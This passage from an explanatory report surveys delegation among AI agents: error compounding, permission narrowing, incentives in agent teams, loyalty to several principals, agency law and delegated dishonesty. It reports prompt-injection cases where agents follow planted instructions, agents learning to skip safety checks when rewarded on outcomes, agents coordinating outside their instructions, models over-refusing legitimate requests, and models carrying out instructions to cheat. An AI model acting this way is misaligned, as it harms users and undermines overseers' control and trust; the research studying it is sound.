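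An explicit rule worked for Haiku too. When the prompt told agents that drew a number below 0.22 to use the smaller server and the rest the larger one, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed an average of 7.46 out of eight jobs. They didn't always complete all eight because how many agents drew a low number varied by chance. A dispatcher that assigned each job to a server could have completed all eight every time.

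## Sub-agents, several principals and responsibility

A dispatcher can stop agents from crowding the same server, but something can also go wrong whenever one agent hands work to another. Suppose a user wants a quiet room near the conference venue for under $200 a night. Her agent asks a sub-agent to list suitable hotels, which asks a third agent to read the hotels' reviews. She gave instructions only to the first agent and may not know that the others exist.

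### Errors and intentions along the chain

If a task has five steps, each step goes right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the whole task succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. With ten steps, it succeeds about 60% of the time. If an agent checks each step and corrects four out of five mistakes, each step becomes 99% reliable and the five-step task succeeds about 95% of the time.

These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so more tasks may finish without any error than the formula predicts. But a checker running on that model is more likely to miss the first agent's mistakes.

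A chain of agents can fail even if each one does exactly what the previous one asked. For example, a user might want a quiet hotel, but her agent shortens her request to "hotels within a mile for under $200". The sub-agent could then return a hotel above a nightclub, which meets both conditions, because it had no way of knowing that she wanted quiet.

Tomašev and colleagues use a concept from research on organisations, the "zone of indifference", to explain how such errors spread. People who accept someone's authority carry out a range of that person's instructions without examining them critically. In current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set this range, and the model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them. A request for cheap hotels is well within the zone. In a long chain, each agent therefore passes a small misunderstanding on to the next.

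They propose that agents notice when a request is harmless in itself but ambiguous in context, and then question the delegator or ask a person. They warn that a sub-agent may not readily do this, because models tend to agree with whoever instructs them. Questions also cost the user more in a chain of agents. If five agents each ask her one question that takes $5 worth of her time, the total is $25. A sub-agent should therefore first ask the agent above it, which may already have the answer.

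Passing the user's original request down the chain of agents would preserve her intention without any agent having to ask questions. But the request may contain private facts that an agent reading hotel reviews does not need, such as the name of the clinic she needs to be near.

The user's agent may also be unable to watch the third agent directly, because the two have no agreement with each other. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the sub-agent monitor the third agent and send a signed report up the chain. The user's agent then has to judge how well the sub-agent checks other agents' work, which a trusted outside party could certify. The sub-agent's operator also has a reason to report favourably on an agent it chose.

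### Permissions that only narrow

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code. It kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the records.

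Hardy's confused deputy problem arises when a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Prompt injection can turn an AI agent into a confused deputy, because the agent reads instructions and untrusted text through the same channel. A hotel can't open the user's files, but its web page might contain an instruction for her agent to send a copy of her passport. In Liu's negotiation tests, 17 open-weight models followed injected instructions in 5% to 57% of the cases that contained them.

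An agent can limit the damage by passing on only the permissions that a sub-task needs. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict which operations a sub-agent can perform as well as which tools it can use, for example by letting it read certain records but not change them. Website operators also need to know whose authority an agent is using. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed credentials that identify the user and the agent and record what the user has authorised.

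*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for combining permissions when one agent calls another. The sub-agent may use only tools that both agents are allowed to use. Its budget and its access to stored data can shrink but not grow, and it inherits any requirement for human approval. Suppose the hotel agent calls a sub-agent to hold a room with a refundable deposit. The table's last column applies these rules and also limits the sub-agent to what the task needs.

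| | User's agent | Sub-agent's usual permissions | Needed for the task | Sub-agent's permissions for this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, calendar, hotel messages, payment | Search, email, hotel messages, payment | Search, hotel messages, payment | Search, hotel messages, payment |
| Budget | $600 | $1,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Personal data | Travel dates, health notes | Whatever a client supplies | Travel dates | Travel dates |
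| Approval | User approves non-refundable payments | None | None | User approves non-refundable payments |

The sub-agent loses its email tool because the user's agent doesn't have one. Otherwise, an agent that the user had barred from sending email could hire another agent to send it.

Taking the lowest budget is not enough when there are several sub-agents. Thirteen sub-agents with $50 each could spend $650, more than the $600 the user allowed, so the agent has to subtract each grant from what it has left.

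In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, software that enforced their rules intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated policy, while agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks. No sub-agent ran under looser restrictions than the agent that called it. The researchers used their own rules and test procedure, so it is unclear how well the software would handle attacks designed by others.

Permissions also need to end when the task does. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling active permissions throughout a chain of agents if monitoring flags suspicious behaviour. A user who cancels her trip needs the same mechanism, because stopping her own agent won't stop a sub-agent that is still bidding for rooms.

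### Effort in a team

Restrictions can stop a sub-agent from doing harm, but they don't give it a reason to check something for another agent's benefit. Holmström analysed this problem in human teams in 1982. Suppose two companies' agents work on one search, and only the joint result is visible. Their efforts e₁ and e₂ produce a result worth e₁ + e₂, and an effort of e costs the company making it e²/2.

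At effort level e, one more unit of effort adds 1 to the result and costs e, so the efficient effort is e = 1. If the companies split the proceeds equally, each receives only half of what its extra effort adds, so it stops at e = 1/2. Their total gain falls from 1 to 3/4. In a team of n members with equal shares, each member's effort falls to 1/n.

Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output among the members solves this problem. An outsider can solve it by keeping the output when the team falls short. For example, the user could pay each company 1 if the total reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one company makes the full effort, the other nets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 by doing the same and is paid nothing if it does less. But if one company expects the other to do no work, it will do none either, because reaching the target alone would cost it 2 and it would be paid only 1.

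This result, like others about incentives, applies directly to companies, but it applies to a language model only if the model responds to a score attached to the outcome. Malenfant (2026) tested whether models do this in a text-based game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

Each of two agents must choose from a list of options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, at a cost k, and doing so means giving up the chance to answer a question of its own, worth 0.35. An agent that gets this information can post a warning before both agents choose.

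In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner's moves so that paying for the information guaranteed success for the pair and not paying guaranteed failure. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the tested agent received a share α. Paying therefore increased its own score only if:

α > 0.35 + k

If k is 0.10, an agent with a share of 0.30 loses 0.15 by paying, although the pair gains 0.55. Each model made 3,015 decisions at various costs and shares. Three of the five models switched close to the predicted threshold. The table shows how often they paid when paying would lower their own score by 0.05, leave it unchanged or raise it by 0.05.

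| Model | Lower by 0.05 | Unchanged | Higher by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, paid more than half the time at every cost and share. Fable paid in 97.9% of the cases where it lost by paying, and Opus in 46.3%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and they sometimes said they gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

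This generosity did not carry over to the full game, in which the models played both parts. Fable paid for the information 55.6% of the time when the cost was zero apart from the lost question, and 5.6% of the time when it was 0.15. Its teams failed at every cost tested. Opus always paid when the cost was zero, and its teams succeeded 93.3% of the time. At a cost of 0.40, it paid only 13.3% of the time, and its teams never succeeded.

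Rewarding the team's result can also teach agents to skip the checks. Malenfant used GEPA, an automated method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. With the new instructions, Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in the game always had the highest visible value, so Muse could avoid it without checking by following the new instructions. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

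Booking agents rewarded only for satisfied users might similarly learn to avoid the cheapest hotel instead of asking about noise. That would work until a quiet hotel became the cheapest. Malenfant's alternative method replays the same situation with and without the check and rewards the agent for the difference the check makes. Agents trained this way kept checking when the pattern changed.

Agents can also cooperate in ways their principals don't want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated with one another outside their instructions.

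### One agent with several principals

A booking agent answers to its user, the company that offers the service and the developer of the underlying model. Economists call this common agency, where one agent serves several principals whose interests may conflict. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed it in 1986 for principals who each offer the agent payments without coordinating.

Suppose the Garden Hotel is worth $20 more to the user than the Station Hotel, but the Station Hotel pays the booking company $30 more in commission. If the user and the company could both pay the agent for its choice, the company would outbid the user and the agent would book the Station Hotel. If the extra commission were only $10, the user would outbid the company. The agent would choose the hotel with the greater total value to its principals, though one of them might be disappointed.

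In practice, the user can't make such a bid. The developer shapes the model in training, the company adds instructions that the user may never see, and she writes hers last. If the company's instructions take priority, the agent can accept a $20 loss to the user to earn the company an extra $5 in commission, and so fail to maximise even the principals' combined gain.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. For example, an agent favours the company that runs it if it steers its user towards hotels that pay commission, and favours its user at other people's expense if it reserves ten rooms and cancels nine.

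An agent's favouritism is hard to notice when its instructions are hidden. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a platform's shopping agent prefers certain sellers even when the same item is available for less. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and sees nothing wrong. The paper argues that she was still harmed under agency law, because she did not get the full benefit of the agent's work.

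*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses an example of approved behavior from OpenAI's guidelines for its models. A shop's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers to describe the shop's own. The paper concludes that an agent that behaved this way would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's. A customer on a shop's website probably expects this, but a user who pays for a personal booking agent expects it to act for her, so the same behavior would mislead her.

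The developer can also change whose interests the agent serves after the user has come to rely on it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that developers keep revising a model's personality, memory and threshold for intervening. A test of the agent's loyalty can therefore become outdated, as can its track record. The paper separates the question of what developers owe users when making these decisions from the question of how the AI system behaves.

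According to *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), no rule requires developers and deployers to disclose such conflicts of interest. The brief recommends a legal duty of loyalty for those whose agents serve consumers, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

### Tests of loyalty

Researchers have mostly tested a simpler kind of loyalty, in which an agent has one principal and talks to someone with opposing interests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that training a model to help whoever it is talking to is wrong for this role. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, covers six kinds of failure:

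- Leakage: the agent states a fact it should withhold, such as the lowest price a seller would accept.
- Capitulation: it gives up the principal's position under pressure.
- Posture: it hints that the principal is in a hurry or willing to bend.
- Authoring: it puts the secret or the concession in a document, such as a sales listing.
- Moderation: it reveals something confidential about a third person.
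- Over-refusal: it rejects a reasonable request from its own principal, such as summarising her own notes.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 situations, each with three different system prompts, and had other models judge the results. Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of cases, one was in between, and three failed in 53.6% to 75.3%. The three worst models leaked in only about 3% of cases and failed mainly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of cases. On a set of new situations, GPT-5 failed 93% of the time.

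A test that counted only leaks would therefore have ranked the least useful agents as the most loyal. Li and Shi wrote a prompt with seven loyalty rules and also trained smaller models to imitate a model given such rules. With both methods, fewer leaks came with more refusals, and neither method produced a model that was very good at avoiding both. Their evidence that this trade-off is a basic limit is weaker, because they tested only a few methods in a small set of situations.

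Liu's negotiation benchmark automatically checks whether agents meet five duties from agency law: loyalty, staying within authority, confidentiality, honesty and diligence. The main score is the share of scenarios in which an agent meets the first three and gets the right outcome. It ranged from 6% to 75% across the 17 models. In some scenarios, the simulated user tightened her limit partway through, and a deal that met only the old limit counted as a breach. Of all the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty, so a confirmed booking is poor evidence that an agent has been loyal.

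Neither benchmark includes a company whose secret instructions conflict with the user's, so they don't show whether an agent would favour the user over the company that deployed it.

### Duties under agency law

Agency law has rules for many of these conflicts. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) is an influential summary of US agency law. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines what the rules for human agents could contribute to the design and regulation of AI agents.

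The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not profit from deals it makes for her, help the other side, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for its own or anyone else's purposes. A human travel agent who secretly took a commission from the Station Hotel would breach this duty. The duty also covers gaps in the principal's instructions, so she doesn't have to forbid every way the agent might exploit her.

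The duty of disclosure requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that she would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties, and to disclose its own breaches. This duty is hard to apply to software because, as Kolt notes, what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question. It is easier to establish what a company knows. Its accounts show whether it receives commissions, so a rule requiring companies to disclose commissions would not depend on what the model "knows". Kolt also discusses presuming that an agent has been disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user.

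An agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a sub-agent, except in an emergency when it can't reach her and has to protect her interests. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. Kolt asks whether an AI sub-agent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the person at the top of the chain. She may need those reports more, since she usually knows less about the sub-agent than her agent does.

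Two or more people can also appoint one agent for the same transaction, which makes them co-principals. Two colleagues who ask one agent to book a shared apartment are a clear example. The user and the booking company are not a clear example if the user believes the agent serves only her. The *Restatement* acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous and change during a transaction. For example, a sub-agent that collects quotes for the user might also be working for one of the hotels.

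### Who answers for the result

Software owes no legal duties. Under the *Restatement*, an agent must be a person, meaning a human being, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and obligations, and a language model is none of these. *AI agent agency* argues that the legal agent is the party that deploys the system. It adds that an AI system can't give a user undivided loyalty by default, because its trainers, hosts and providers also impose rules on it.

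Kolt accepts the point and uses agency law as a source of principles without claiming that it applies directly to AI agents. One alternative is to program AI agents to care about having their own money, so that they have something to lose. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's reply that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to compensate him. The case involved a small claim and a chatbot that only gave information, so it leaves open how courts would divide responsibility for an agent that spends money through several sub-agents.

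An agent's agreements can also bind its user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract between the people who use them even if nobody reviewed the terms.

Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for harm to outsiders if she authorised or later approved the agent's wrongful act, or if she was negligent in choosing, training or supervising the agent and could have foreseen the harm. Kolt suggests a similar rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doubts that foreseeability is the right limit for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

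In general, the more independently a human agent works, the less likely the principal is to be liable for the agent's wrongful acts. If the same were true of AI agents, a company could reduce its liability by supervising them less. Kolt therefore proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

Suppose a sub-agent tells every hotel within a mile about the user's kidney disease. The booking company chose the sub-agent and gave it the health notes, so it could most easily have prevented the leak. The model's developer might share the liability if it had seen such leaks in its own tests and not warned the company. The user could neither see the sub-agent nor restrict it, so she is the least responsible.

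The *Restatement* sets a higher standard of care for agents with special skills, which suggests holding a specialised AI travel agent to a higher standard than a general assistant. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies whose agents are less safe.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

These rules mostly protect a principal from her agent, but delegating can also make principals less honest, as in some of the experiments Han and colleagues reviewed. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a die-rolling task in which participants could earn more by falsely reporting higher numbers.

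When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a program by writing explicit rules, about three-quarters were honest. When they only set the program's goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, no more than 16% were. A person who chooses profit can leave the method to the machine and doesn't have to write a plainly dishonest rule such as "report a six when the die shows a two". The scale also presented profit as an ordinary option, which may have encouraged cheating.

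Köbis and colleagues then gave human agents and language models the same written instructions. The models were much more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Warnings against cheating reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on cheating in that task, placed in the user's prompt, but a user who hopes to profit from cheating has no reason to include it.
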